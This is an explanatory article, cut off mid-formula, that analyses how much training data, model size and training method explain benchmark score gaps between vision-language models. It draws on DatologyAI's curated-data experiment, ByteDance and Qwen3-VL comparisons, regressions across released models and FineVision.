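# Training Data, Model Size and Method as Explanations of Performance Gaps between Vision-Language Models

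## What is being compared, and what the data explanation claims

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to find information in scanned documents, explain charts, transcribe writing in photographs and turn screenshots of web pages into code. Researchers score them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The scores differ widely, even between models of the same size. One explanation is that most of the difference comes from the training data, and little from the models' design or training procedure.

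The data explanation is difficult to test because a new model usually arrives with new data, a new design and a new training procedure at once. Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024) objected in *What matters when building vision-language models?* that developers often didn't justify their design choices, which made it hard to tell which ones improved performance.

### From an image to an answer

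Most VLMs have three parts. The largest is the language backbone, a language model already trained on text. The vision encoder turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers), and a small network, the connector, converts those vectors into a form the backbone can take as input. Developers usually start from an existing encoder and backbone. Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024) explain in *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* that learning a mapping between two pretrained models often takes less computing than training both from scratch.

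The encoder has its own training history. CLIP, an influential early encoder, learned from 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. Training pushed each image's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the same batch. SigLIP, now a common choice, learns from similar pairs but is trained to classify each pair separately as matching or not.

*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, describes a small VLM. The model joins a backbone of 1.7 billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) to a SigLIP2 encoder of 0.4 billion, so the backbone holds about four fifths of the total. Suppose the input is a science diagram, 384 pixels square, with a multiple-choice question about it. The encoder divides the diagram into a 27-by-27 grid and produces a vector of 1,152 numbers for each of the 729 patches.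 The model then joins these vectors in threes, which leaves 243 vectors of 3,456 numbers. The connector, a two-layer network, maps each of these to the backbone's input width.

The backbone now processes a single sequence of 243 visual tokens and the tokens of the question (a text token is a word or part of one). It computes a probability for every possible next token. DatologyAI's evaluation always picks the most likely one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until the answer is complete. On diagram questions of this kind, the answer was a single token, such as the letter of an option. The model splits larger pictures into as many as 12 tiles and adds a reduced copy of the whole picture, so one dense page can take up 13 × 243 = 3,159 of the 4,096 tokens in the training context.

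Some VLMs are not assembled from pretrained parts. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) still describes assembly as a prevailing method but notes a shift towards early fusion, in which developers mix images into training from the start. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) lists several recent examples, including Kimi K3, whose developers trained the vision encoder from scratch. These models have no separate text-only backbone, so an experimenter cannot hold the backbone fixed and vary only the image data.

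### The training stages and their data

Training an assembled VLM begins with text alone. The backbone learns to predict the next token in web pages, books, code and similar material. *LoopVL* (Qian, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trained its own backbone of roughly a billion parameters on 75 billion tokens of text. Commercial backbones are trained on trillions, and most VLM developers use one whose text data they did not choose.

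Image-text training comes next. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team did this in four steps. The team first froze the encoder and the backbone and trained only the connector, on 67 billion tokens of captioned images, visual knowledge collections and text-recognition data. It then trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens, mixing plain text with illustrated documents, visual questions and answers, science problems and some video. The third step used another trillion tokens with longer inputs, and the fourth used 100 billion tokens with very long inputs.

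Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, uses examples containing an image, a question or request, and the desired answer. The Qwen team used about 1.2 million examples, a third of them text only. Many developers then add preference optimisation, which uses human judgements of which of two answers is better, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. With verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's own answers, for instance by comparing the result of a calculation with the known one. The smaller Qwen3-VL models were also distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a stronger model. The team used only text for distillation and reports that reasoning about images improved as well.

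Labs differ in what they call pretraining and what they call fine-tuning. DatologyAI describes all the training in *20/20 Vision Language Models* as "pretraining" and says it ran no supervised fine-tuning. Yet its starting corpus, about ten million single-image examples from MAmmoTH-VL, is instruction data, made up of questions and answers about photographs, charts, documents and mathematics. In *What Transfers from Text to Vision?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a connector on about 5 million samples and then the whole model on about 12 million, and they call the second step fine-tuning. The Qwen team included visual question answering and some instruction-following data in pretraining. A finding that "pretraining data matters" may therefore be a finding about instruction data, so it is safer to compare studies by the contents of the corpus than by the name of the training stage.

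### The data explanation as a testable claim

*DataComp for Vision-Language Models (DCVLM)*, a project description from EuroHPC JU, the European Union's supercomputing body, gives a strong version of the data explanation. It states that VLM performance scales with compute, architecture and, "most critically, the quantity and quality of training data". It also states that systematic knowledge of how data composition affects models remains limited.

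To make this testable, take two models, X and Y, of which Y scores higher. Build a third with X's architecture and X's training method, and train it on Y's data. The share of the gap that the data explains is then

share = (score of the third model − score of X) / (score of Y − score of X).

Suppose X scores 50, Y scores 60, and the third model, which uses X's architecture and method with Y's data, scores 58. The share of the gap it closes is 0.8, which supports the data explanation. A score of 51 would count against it. The experiment can also be reversed, using Y's architecture and method with X's data. This may give a different share, because some designs may benefit more than others from the same data.

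"Data" in this claim can mean three things, and each leads to a different prediction.

The first is the mixture, the share of training that each type or source of data receives. If the mixture matters, two models trained on the same number of tokens will score differently when those shares differ. *DataComp-VLM* (Farina, Udandarao et al., 2026) provides a test bed for this. It collects 160 datasets of four types (captioned images, documents that interleave pictures and text, plain text, and instruction data) and lets participants filter and mix them to train models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 6.25 to 200 billion tokens. The paper concludes from its own experiments that mixing matters more than filtering. DatologyAI tests a broader form of curation that also removes duplicates and adds synthetic examples, so any gain need not come from the mixture.

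Another version of the data explanation is that fine-tuning on more instruction examples, in the same proportions, should give higher scores. The number of distinct examples is easy to confuse with the length of training. A lab that doubles its examples and still trains on each one once also doubles its compute, so the gain may come from longer training. If the lab keeps the token budget fixed, the extra examples replace repeats of old ones, and any gain comes from having more distinct examples.

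The third version places the cause earlier, in the scale of pretraining. Li and colleagues point out that backbones with the same number of parameters can be trained on substantially different amounts of text, and that most providers do not disclose the amount. Training compute is usually estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For DatologyAI's model, with 2.1 billion parameters and 25 billion tokens, this gives about 3.15 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. That covers only the image-text stage, and the model's lifetime compute is much larger because it also includes the text pretraining of the backbone and the training of the encoder.

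*Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues for the pretraining version of the data explanation by elimination. Changes to one component after another raised a weak VLM from 52.8% to 73.4% on fine-grained classification, which requires identifying specific categories, such as a species of bird. The model still trailed the strongest one by about 12 points, which the study attributes mainly to the scale of pretraining data. This is suggestive at best, since the remaining gap also includes the effects of any differences that nobody tested.

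### What counts as method

The rival explanation is that performance gaps come from method, which has two parts. Architecture covers the encoder, connector, backbone design and image resolution. Training method is how developers train the model on given data, including the objective, the order of the stages, which parts they freeze, and whether they use supervised or reinforcement learning. Laurençon and colleagues similarly separated model architecture from training procedure.

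Some choices are hard to classify as data, size or method. Replacing one backbone with another of the same size changes data as well as architecture, because the new backbone brings different text pretraining. Distillation is a training method, but its effect depends on text that another model wrote. The timing of images in training is a matter of method, even when the examples are the same. According to *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026), adding images late favours vision and adding them early protects text ability, but the visual advantage of adding them late shrinks as models grow. The effect of a method can thus depend on size, which is another reason to treat size separately from data and method.

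### Two gaps that need different explanations

Explanations of why one model scores higher than another commonly address two kinds of gap. A same-size gap is the difference in score between two models with about equal parameter counts. A size gap is the difference in score between a small and a large model trained on the same data by the same recipe. The invented scores below are for four models, in two sizes and trained on two datasets. The models share a training method and, apart from size, an architecture.

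| | Dataset A | Dataset B | Same-size gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50 | 58 | 8 |
| Large model | 60 | 68 | 8 |
| Size gap | 10 | 10 | |

Data explains all of the performance gap between models of the same size, because the two models in a row differ only in their training data. It explains none of the gap between models of different sizes, because the two models in a column trained on identical examples. These are separate claims, so evidence for one does not support the other.

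A diagonal comparison, where the models differ in both size and training data, can be misleading. In this example, dataset B raises the scores of the small and large models by 8 points each, so the gap between them stays at 10 points. Comparing the small model trained on dataset B (58) with the large model trained on dataset A (60) makes it look as if better data has nearly closed that gap.

Data can still affect a size gap indirectly. If the large model scored 74 on dataset B instead of 68, the size gap would be 10 points on dataset A and 16 on dataset B. The two models in each column would still share their data, so a difference in data wouldn't explain the gap between them. But the choice of dataset would affect how much the extra parameters raise the score, and detecting that effect requires all four scores.

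Models in a published family seldom differ only in size. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models have a smaller vision encoder than the larger models, and the team used distillation specifically to strengthen its lightweight models. Parameter count is also an imperfect measure of size. Qian and colleagues' model reuses its 32 layers to perform 128 layer calls, and training it took about 2.7 times as much compute as training an ordinary 32-layer model of the same width on the same number of tokens.

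### What an average and a percentage point mean

Most of these comparisons use an average over many benchmarks. *20/20 Vision Language Models* uses 20, Li and colleagues use 35, and the core suite of Farina and colleagues has 33 tasks. Researchers usually score a model from 0 to 100 on each benchmark and take the plain mean, so a benchmark with a few hundred questions counts as much as one with many thousands. Differences between scores are measured in percentage points (pp). A rise from 60% to 61% is one point, or ten more correct answers on a test of 1,000 questions. In an average of 20 benchmarks, a one-point gain can come from one point on every benchmark or 20 points on a single one.

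A one-point difference can also be due to chance. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, its score on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of questions alone. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces this noise, but scores also vary between training runs. When DatologyAI trained its two-billion-parameter baseline three times with different random seeds, the 20-benchmark average had a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

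The choice of benchmarks also affects which model scores higher. Three of DatologyAI's 20 are versions of RefCOCO, a test in which the model must locate the object that a phrase describes. On the full suite, InternVL3-2B averages 58.6 and its successor, InternVL3.5-2B, averages 55.6. Without the three RefCOCO tests, the newer model leads by 61.4 to 60.4. Gaps between larger and smaller models hide similar reversals. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, compared 19 models from four families question by question. They found 375 combinations of question category and model pair in which the larger model did worse than the smaller one from the same family.

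## Comparisons of published models

Published models provide the easiest evidence to gather about VLM performance, since anyone can compare them on the same benchmarks without training anything. Two comparisons from 2026 seem to favour the data explanation. In each, a model with relatively little image-text training outperformed or nearly matched one with far more. But the models also differed in other ways, some of which could explain the results.

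### DatologyAI's model against InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL

In *20/20 Vision Language Models*, DatologyAI compared its 2-billion-parameter (2B) model, trained on curated data, with Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternVL3.5-2B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-2B. DatologyAI's model beat InternVL3.5-2B by 9.9 percentage points with about 17 times less training compute, and came within 1.8 points of Qwen3-VL-2B with about 87 times less compute. The table below divides the 20 benchmarks by whether DatologyAI used their task formats when designing its training data.

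| | DatologyAI 2B | InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text training tokens | 25 billion | 381 billion | 2.17 trillion |
| Image-text training compute (operations) | 3.15 × 10²⁰ | 5.26 × 10²¹ | 2.73 × 10²² |
| Average, all 20 benchmarks | 65.5 | 55.6 | 67.3 |
| Average, 11 benchmarks whose formats guided the curation | 70.5 | 51.5 | 70.5 |
| Average, other 9 benchmarks | 59.4 | 60.7 | 63.3 |
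| Mean answer length (tokens) | 42 | 129 | 102 |

All of DatologyAI's lead over InternVL3.5-2B comes from the 11 benchmarks whose formats guided the data curation. On the other nine, InternVL3.5-2B is ahead by about 1 pp. DatologyAI's model ties with Qwen3-VL-2B on the 11 and trails it by almost 4 pp on the rest. The targeted data may well have produced the gains on those 11 benchmarks, but the averages over all 20 make the model look more broadly competitive than it is.

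The three RefCOCO object-location tests account for 8.6 of the 9.9 points. InternVL3.5-2B scores 21 to 27 on them, while InternVL3.5-4B scores 70 to 78. The 2B model wrote about 140 tokens per answer on these tests, against 23 for the 4B model. The 2B model may have surrounded its coordinates with text that the scoring program could not parse, in which case its low scores partly reflect answer format. If it had matched the 4B model on these three tests, DatologyAI's lead would have been 2.3 points.

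The narrow gap to Qwen3-VL-2B also depends on the choice of tests. On DatBench, DatologyAI's own suite, the gap is 5.3 percentage points. DatBench leaves out questions that a model can answer without seeing the image and turns multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones where possible.

The compute ratios need a similar correction, because they leave out the text pretraining of the backbone, which is Qwen3-1.7B in all three models. If this pretraining used 10 trillion tokens, a round number chosen for illustration, it would have taken about 1.0 × 10²³ operations by the 6ND estimate, over 300 times as many as DatologyAI's own training run. Adding these operations to both models' totals would reduce the ratio between Qwen3-VL-2B and DatologyAI's model from 87 to about 1.3.

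The ratio of 87 is still the relevant one for a developer who can download the backbone free of charge, but it is misleading as an explanation of where the model's abilities came from. The count also omits the training of the vision encoder and the compute used to generate data with other models. DatologyAI's starting corpus contains answers that open models had rewritten to be longer, and the company added synthetic examples of its own.

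Qwen3-VL-2B's larger training budget also covered video and very long inputs, which these benchmarks barely test. Of the 20 benchmarks, 19 use single images. The exception is BLINK, which requires comparing several images, and Qwen3-VL-2B leads on it by 55.7 to 44.8.

The models also differ in post-training. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL both went through instruction tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, and DatologyAI argues that the comparison is demanding because its own model did not. That is partly fair, but DatologyAI used instruction data from the start, so its model had ample training in answering questions about images.

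Post-training may also explain why the public models write longer answers. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, Qwen3-VL-2B wrote 446 tokens per question and scored 59.7, while DatologyAI's model wrote fewer than three and scored 53.6. Longer answers let a model work through intermediate steps, so some of the 6-point gap may come from extra computation while answering. But longer answers don't always bring a large gain. On AI2D, a test of science diagrams, Qwen3-VL-2B wrote about 300 tokens per question and DatologyAI's model wrote one token, yet Qwen3-VL-2B led by only half a point.

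The models differ in so many ways that their scores cannot show how much of any gap came from the data. DatologyAI's matched experiment, which changed only the training data, is much better evidence for its claim.

### ByteDance's models against Qwen3-VL

A comparison from ByteDance comes closer to holding the design fixed. In *DecoupleMix*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched for a better data mixture and then trained two models on 80 billion image-text tokens. By DatologyAI's count, Qwen3-VL trained on about 27 times as many. Over 16 benchmarks, ByteDance's 4B model and Qwen3-VL-4B both scored 62.5. ByteDance's 1B model scored 52.3, compared with 53.7 for Qwen3-VL-2B.

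The 4B model follows the Qwen3-VL architecture. Its backbone is Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a text-only model from the same family as Qwen3-VL's backbone, and its vision encoder comes directly from Qwen3-VL. Only the connector started from random values. Differences in architecture therefore probably do not explain the tie, which makes this comparison more informative than DatologyAI's.

The shared encoder also complicates the comparison because it had already been trained on Qwen3-VL's roughly two trillion tokens, which ByteDance's token count excludes. The backbone had also already been trained to follow text instructions. The result suggests that developers can build a good model without repeating trillions of tokens of image-text training if they reuse an encoder trained on those tokens. It does not show whether 80 billion tokens would have been enough with an encoder from another source.

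Xie and colleagues describe the comparison as "descriptive rather than causal" because the models differ in data, scale and training. Their paper also doesn't name the backbone of ByteDance's 1B model. The gap between that model and Qwen3-VL-2B depends heavily on PuzzleVQA, a test of abstract visual patterns, where ByteDance's model scored 30.2 and Qwen3-VL-2B scored 13.4. Without that test, ByteDance's model trails by 2.6 percentage points instead of 1.4.

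ByteDance ran every model itself under one protocol, which avoids the common problem of copying rivals' scores from papers that used other settings. But a uniform protocol can still favour some models. ByteDance turned questions into multiple choice where it could, which suits a model without multimodal instruction tuning, since choosing a letter takes less skill than composing an answer. It also showed every model only eight frames of each video, which gives a model trained on long videos little chance to use that training.

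DatologyAI and ByteDance obtained different scores for Qwen3-VL-2B. On RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, DatologyAI measured 55.4 and ByteDance 64.1. Across the five benchmarks that appear in both reports, the model averaged 69.1 in DatologyAI's tests and 71.0 in ByteDance's. If both companies tested the same version, the evaluation procedure alone changed the average by 1.9 percentage points, which is as large as the gap between DatologyAI's model and Qwen3-VL-2B.

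### Small models that beat larger ones

The number of parameters does not determine performance on its own. In DatologyAI's tests, Qwen3-VL-2B averaged 67.3, higher than the larger InternVL3.5-4B at 65.3. Qwen3.5-2B, from Alibaba's next generation, averaged 69.4. DatologyAI's 1B model averaged 61.9, ahead of InternVL3-2B (58.6) and InternVL3.5-2B.

Tether AI Research released a more extreme example, VisionPsy2-850M, in December 2026. Local Model Watch's *VisionPsy2* (2026) reports the developer's own measurements, in which VisionPsy2-850M averages 69.30 over 26 benchmarks and Qwen3.5-2B averages 69.25. The margin is far too small to establish a winner, but a tie is notable because VisionPsy2-850M has less than half the parameters. Qwen3.5-2B scored slightly higher in reasoning and knowledge (64.3 to 63.6), while VisionPsy2-850M scored higher in document reading, visual perception and instruction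 following.

AiSeek's *VisionPsy2‑850M tops sub‑4 B VLMs with a 69.30 benchmark average* (2026) reports that, in Tether's comparison, VisionPsy2-850M outscored Ministral-3-3B, which is 4.5 times its size, and Gemma4-E4B, which is 5.3 times its size. VisionPsy2-850M also matched InternVL3.5-4B, which has 5.6 times as many parameters.

Tether built VisionPsy2-850M from Qwen3.5-0.8B, which scores 59.70 on the same tests, and kept its architecture, so the gain of 9.6 pp had to come from further training. Tether first used distillation, training the model to imitate Qwen3.5-2B's scores for possible next tokens, then used reinforcement learning and preference optimisation. This changed the method and the data together, so either could explain the gain. The 2B model that VisionPsy2-850M matched was also its teacher, so a small model can reach a larger model's score partly by learning from it.

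Tether's smaller release, VisionPsy2-490M, has 44% fewer parameters than Qwen3.5-0.8B. Tether removed layers, narrowed others and cut the vocabulary, then used distillation to recover the lost performance. The reduced model averaged 60.98, slightly above the original, but having fewer parameters hurt some skills much more than others. It scored 68.1 on reading documents, against 70.1 for the original, and trailed VisionPsy2-850M by 11.7 pp in reasoning and knowledge.

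A small model's wins over larger ones are less impressive when they come from selected benchmarks. Tether AI Research's *VisionPsy-Nano* reports that an earlier model, with 460 million parameters, outscored every tested model between 0.75 and 1 billion parameters on three of the 17 benchmarks in the evaluation. With that many benchmarks, a small model can win a few through a particular strength or by chance, even when the larger models are better overall.

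Performance can also differ between releases of the same size. Liquid AI increased pretraining from 10 to 28 trillion tokens between two versions of its 450-million-parameter model. It also applied preference optimisation and reinforcement learning to the newer version and taught it to draw boxes around objects. The score on RefCOCO-M, which tests this skill, rose from 0 to 81.28. That increase alone would add about 4 points to an average of 20 benchmarks. It comes from teaching the model a skill the older version lacked, so it would be little evidence of the value of the additional 18 trillion tokens.

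These cases are enough to reject the idea that parameter count determines performance, but they do not identify what does, and developers with similar evidence credit different causes. In *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026) present a model that competes with InternVL3.5-4B and surpasses Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They emphasise two architectural changes, one of which adds small sets of weights to the backbone for visual input. In *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report*, the Douyin SAIL Team and LV-NUS Lab (2025) attribute leading results at 2B and 8B to several innovations, including data curation and a new sequence of training stages. DatologyAI credits data curation alone. A benchmark lead over published rivals is consistent with all three explanations.

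### Regressions over many released models

Pooling many models might seem to solve the problem, because individual peculiarities could average out. A researcher could collect the scores of released VLMs and fit an equation such as

score = a + b · log₁₀ N + c · log₁₀ D + d · A + error,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of image-text training tokens, and A describes a feature of the architecture, such as the type of encoder. The coefficient c would estimate how many points a tenfold increase in tokens adds when size and architecture stay the same.

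DatologyAI's figures for public models show how such an estimate can go wrong. They include four 2B models, InternVL3, InternVL3.5, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5, trained on between 244 billion and 4 trillion tokens. A straight line through their scores rises by about 11 points for every tenfold increase in tokens and accounts for 90% of the variation, but the slope falls to about 5 points without the three RefCOCO tests. Extended down to 25 billion tokens, the original line predicts a score of about 46 for DatologyAI's 2B model, which scored 65.5. Four models are too few for a reliable regression, and 25 billion tokens is well outside their range, but an error of almost 20 points still suggests that token count is a poor substitute for a description of the data.

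The predictors would still be correlated in a larger sample, because data, encoders and post-training tend to change together from one release to the next. Suppose a tenfold increase in tokens adds 3 points, and labs that make this increase also adopt post-training that adds 5 points. A regression that omits post-training will then attribute all 8 points to the extra tokens.

Including post-training in the regression removes that bias but can make the estimate too imprecise to use. Correlation among predictors multiplies the variance of a predictor's coefficient by 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of that predictor's variation that the other predictors explain. If the others explain 90% of the variation in token count, the variance of the token-count coefficient grows tenfold and its margin of error about threefold.

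The effect of tokens is even harder to isolate in DatologyAI's figures, because every model in a family has the same token count. InternVL3.5-2B and InternVL3.5-4B both trained on 381 billion tokens, and both sizes of Qwen3-VL on 2.17 trillion. A researcher who adds a separate regression term for each family, to capture its encoder and training method, cannot estimate the effect of tokens. Without those terms, the estimate for tokens includes the effects of everything else that differs between the families.

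The effect of size is easier to estimate because size varies within families, but the effect differs between them. Moving from 2B to 4B raised the average by 9.7 pp for InternVL3.5, 4.5 pp for Qwen3-VL and 1.4 pp for Qwen3.5. Most of the increase for InternVL3.5 comes from the three RefCOCO tests, where answer format may have lowered the smaller model's scores. A single coefficient for size would describe none of the three families well.

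Comparisons of published models often lack the most important predictor, the composition of the training data. Xie and colleagues note that the developers of leading models do not disclose their data recipes, and *20/20 Vision Language Models* observes that VLM research usually describes a training mixture only by its number of image-text pairs. A regression can include that number but not the shares of documents, charts and photographs, the amount of synthetic text or the accuracy of the answers. If the mixture drives performance, its effect will end up in the error term or in the coefficients of variables that correlate with it, such as the name of the lab.

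Released models are also less independent than regression requires. InternVL3.5-2B, Qwen3-VL-2B and DatologyAI's 2B model share a backbone, ByteDance's models use Qwen3-VL's encoder, and both VisionPsy2 models descend from Qwen3.5. Counting each as a separate observation overstates the evidence. Developers also choose which models to release, so a training run that fails to beat its predecessor may never appear in the sample. Adding more models won't separate the effects of data and method while labs keep changing both between releases. Separating them requires training models that differ in only one respect.

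## Experiments that change only the training data

In a data-only experiment, researchers train the same model by the same procedure on two different datasets, for the same number of tokens. Apart from chance, any difference in score must then come from the data. DatologyAI published such an experiment in May 2026. The company ran it at three model sizes, so readers can also compare the effect of better data with that of more parameters.

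### DatologyAI's matched experiment

In *20/20 Vision Language Models*, DatologyAI compared a public dataset with its own curated version by training models on each at three sizes, which it calls 1B, 2B and 4B. The models have Qwen3 backbones of 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and the same SigLIP2 encoder of 0.4 billion. Every run used 25 billion tokens, the same learning rate and the same number of steps. DatologyAI repeated each run with three random seeds and averaged the scores.

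The public dataset is the single-image part of MAmmoTH-VL, which DatologyAI changed in four ways:

- It removed duplicates. MAmmoTH-VL combines many datasets that reuse the same images and text, so a model trained on the original sees some material far more often than the rest.
- It adjusted the mixture to improve balance and coverage, and to include more of the material that helps with the tasks it cared about.
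- It filtered out malformed and uninformative examples. The filters assess the image and the text together, because a clear photograph and a fluent answer still make a bad example if they do not match. DatologyAI tuned the filters to keep examples that were rare but useful.
- It added synthetic examples. Some broaden the coverage of the whole dataset, and others teach particular skills.

DatologyAI reports results only for the complete pipeline, so there is no way to tell how much each change contributed. These are the average scores on the 20 public benchmarks:

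| | 1B | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 48.9 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| Curated data | 61.9 | 65.5 | 68.7 |
| Gain from curation | 13.0 | 11.7 | 14.0 |

The gains are far larger than the variation between seeds. Longer answers don't explain them either, since at 2B the model trained on the original data gave answers about a third longer on average than the one trained on curated data. The experiment therefore shows that data alone can produce a gap of 12 to 14 percentage points between models of the same size. It doesn't show that data alone caused the gaps between published models, whose training datasets may differ less than these two.

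### Splitting a gap between data and size

The 1B model trained on the original data scored 48.9 and the 4B model trained on the curated data scored 68.7, a difference of 19.8 points. The other two scores make it possible to divide this difference between data and size, but the split depends on which change comes first.

If the data changes first, the score rises from 48.9 to 61.9, so data contributes 13.0 points. Enlarging the model then adds the remaining 6.8. If the size changes first, the score rises from 48.9 to 54.7, so size contributes 5.8 points and data the remaining 14.0. Neither order is more correct than the other, so a reasonable summary is the average of the two:

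data = (13.0 + 14.0) / 2 = 13.5 points

size = (6.8 + 5.8) / 2 = 6.3 points

Game theorists call this average over all orders the Shapley value. By this measure, data accounts for about 68% of the gap and size for 32%. The results from the two orders differ by one point because curation helped the 4B model slightly more than the 1B model. With three seeds per model, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

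The 68% is specific to these two datasets and two model sizes, so it doesn't estimate how much data matters for VLMs in general. A messier starting dataset would have made data look more important, and a 70B model in place of the 4B one would probably have made size look more important.

The curated 1B model also beat the original-data 4B model, 61.9 to 54.7, with less than a quarter of the training compute. DatologyAI describes this as closing a fourfold gap in scale, but the two models differed in training data as well as size. When both sizes trained on the same data, the 4B model led by 5.8 points with the original data and 6.8 with the curated data, so curation did not narrow the gap between the two sizes.

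### How much of the gain comes from locating objects

Four of the 20 benchmarks test grounding, the ability to locate an object in an image. They are the three RefCOCO tests and PixMo Points, in which the model has to point at objects. At 2B parameters, curation raised the average on these four tests from 31 to 65. Gains on these tests account for 6.8 of the 11.7 points by which the average across all 20 benchmarks rose at 2B, and 9.1 of the 14.0 points at 4B.

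DatologyAI checked whether the grounding gain was a quirk of scoring. On RefCOCO, the model draws a box around the target object. When an answer counted as correct if the centre of the model's box fell inside the correct box, the 2B model improved from 69.7% to 91.0%. Under a stricter measure, which requires the overlap between the two boxes to be at least 70% of the total area they cover, it improved from 14.6% to 70.0%.

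The improvement is therefore real but fairly narrow. The model trained on the original data usually found the right object but drew a poor box around it. DatologyAI had used the RefCOCO format to guide its curation, and targeted examples can directly teach a skill like drawing tight boxes.

The grounding tests also made extra parameters look less useful than they were on other tasks. On the original data, the 4B model averaged 24 on the four grounding tests, compared with 30 for the 1B model, which lowered the larger model's overall score. The table below repeats the calculation on different sets of benchmarks, using DatologyAI's published scores. DatBench, the company's own suite, covers nine skills.

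| Benchmarks | Original 1B | Curated 1B | Original 4B | Curated 4B | Average data effect | Average size effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 public tests | 48.9 | 61.9 | 54.7 | 68.7 | 13.5 | 6.3 |
| 16 public tests, without grounding | 53.5 | 61.8 | 62.4 | 68.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| 9 public tests whose formats did not guide curation | 46.3 | 56.4 | 55.3 | 62.2 | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| DatBench, all 9 skills | 40.8 | 49.5 | 48.2 | 59.9 | 10.2 | 8.9 |
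| DatBench, without grounding | 42.0 | 46.7 | 50.6 | 57.2 | 5.6 | 9.5 |

When grounding is excluded, data and size matter about equally on the public tests, and size matters more on DatBench. The curated 1B model no longer beats the original-data 4B model on either suite. The claim that data matters twice as much as size therefore depends on grounding, a single skill that models learned poorly from the original dataset.

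The effect of curation on the size gap also varies. Without grounding, curation narrows the gap from 9.0 to 6.7 points on the public tests but widens it from 8.6 to 10.5 on DatBench. In every row, the curated 4B model leads the curated 1B model by at least 5.8 points.

### Whether the gains extend beyond the targeted tests

A curation company could raise its scores by producing training examples that resemble the benchmarks. At 2B parameters, scores rose by 15.4 points on the 11 public tests whose formats guided the curation and by 7.2 points on the other nine. Most of that difference comes from the four grounding tests. Scores on the other seven targeted tests rose by only 4.8 points, less than on the untargeted ones. Copying test formats therefore can't explain most of the gain outside grounding.

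However, almost four fifths of the total gain on the nine untargeted tests came from three tests of spatial understanding, such as judging which of two objects is closer to the camera. Scores on these three, CVBench-2D, CVBench-3D and 3DSRBench, rose by 13 to 21 points. Scores on the other six rose by 2.3 points on average, and by less than one point on each of the two captioning tests among them. DatologyAI counts a benchmark as untargeted even if it tests a similar ability to a targeted one, so examples that taught the model to locate objects may also have helped with the spatial tests.

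The smaller gains include a rise from 41.7 to 44.8 on the multi-image test BLINK, although the curated dataset contains only single images. The score on a test of identifying brands from product photographs rose from 31.5 to 36.7.

DatologyAI also compared the 2B models on open-ended questions, for which AI agents chose the images and wrote the prompts. On 67 questions that required specific recognition, such as naming a bird species or a make of car, the curated model gave the better answer 44 times and the original-data model never did. On 15 questions about things that were absent from the image, the curated model did better on seven and the original-data model on four, too few cases to support a claim about honesty.

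The benefit of curation is less stable across training settings than it appears from the overall scores. DatologyAI repeated the 2B experiment with longer training sequences, keeping the total number of tokens fixed. The gain on all 20 tests was 11.7 points with sequences of 4,096 tokens, 10.3 with 8,192 and 11.9 with 16,384, and the company concludes that curation is robust. Without the four grounding tests, the gains were 6.2, 3.6 and 3.1 points. The overall gain stayed high at the longest setting largely because the RefCOCO scores of the model trained on the original data fell sharply, to between 12 and 14. Outside grounding, lengthening the sequences halved the benefit of the same curated data, so an estimate of the data effect under one method may not hold under another.

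### What the curated data includes

DatologyAI matched the two datasets by the number of training tokens, but the curated one took more work to produce, and the comparison does not count the compute used to generate its synthetic examples. Synthetic examples can also transfer capabilities from the model that generated them, much as distillation does. If most of the gain came from them, the result would show that a small model benefits from a capable teacher. If most of it came from removing duplicates and changing the mixture, a developer could get similar results by reorganising data it already had. The study cannot distinguish these cases because it does not test the four changes separately.

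DatologyAI also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells data curation. It chose the baseline dataset, the training settings and the benchmarks, and it describes its pipeline only in outline, so outside researchers cannot rebuild the curated dataset from the paper. However, it published every model's score on every benchmark, which makes the checks above possible. It acknowledges that it tested only one source dataset, one family of backbones and one training recipe.

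### FineVision and earlier open datasets

Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) also found large differences between models trained on different public datasets. In *FineVision*, they combined more than 200 public sources into a dataset of 24 million examples, then trained the same 460-million-parameter model on it and on each of three earlier open datasets for 20,000 steps. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, training on FineVision gave a score 5.1 points higher than training on Cambrian-7M, 12.7 higher than The Cauldron and 14.3 higher than LLaVA-OneVision. The lead remained after the researchers removed training images that closely resembled test images. They rescaled each benchmark to a range of 0 to 100 before averaging, so these points are not directly comparable with DatologyAI's.

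FineVision is the largest of the four datasets, and a model trained on it for 20,000 steps goes through it slightly more than once. In the same number of steps, a model trained on a smaller dataset sees each example many times. FineVision's advantage may therefore come partly from having more distinct examples and partly from a better selection of them. The training curves give some support to the first explanation, because the FineVision model was behind for the first few thousand steps and took the lead only after about one full pass through its data.

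Size alone doesn't account for the ranking, though. LLaVA-OneVision has 3.9 million examples, more than twice as many as The Cauldron's 1.8 million, but it produced the weaker model. Wiedmann and colleagues also measured how evenly each dataset covers different kinds of image. They represented every image as a vector, found the directions in which the vectors vary, and calculated

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

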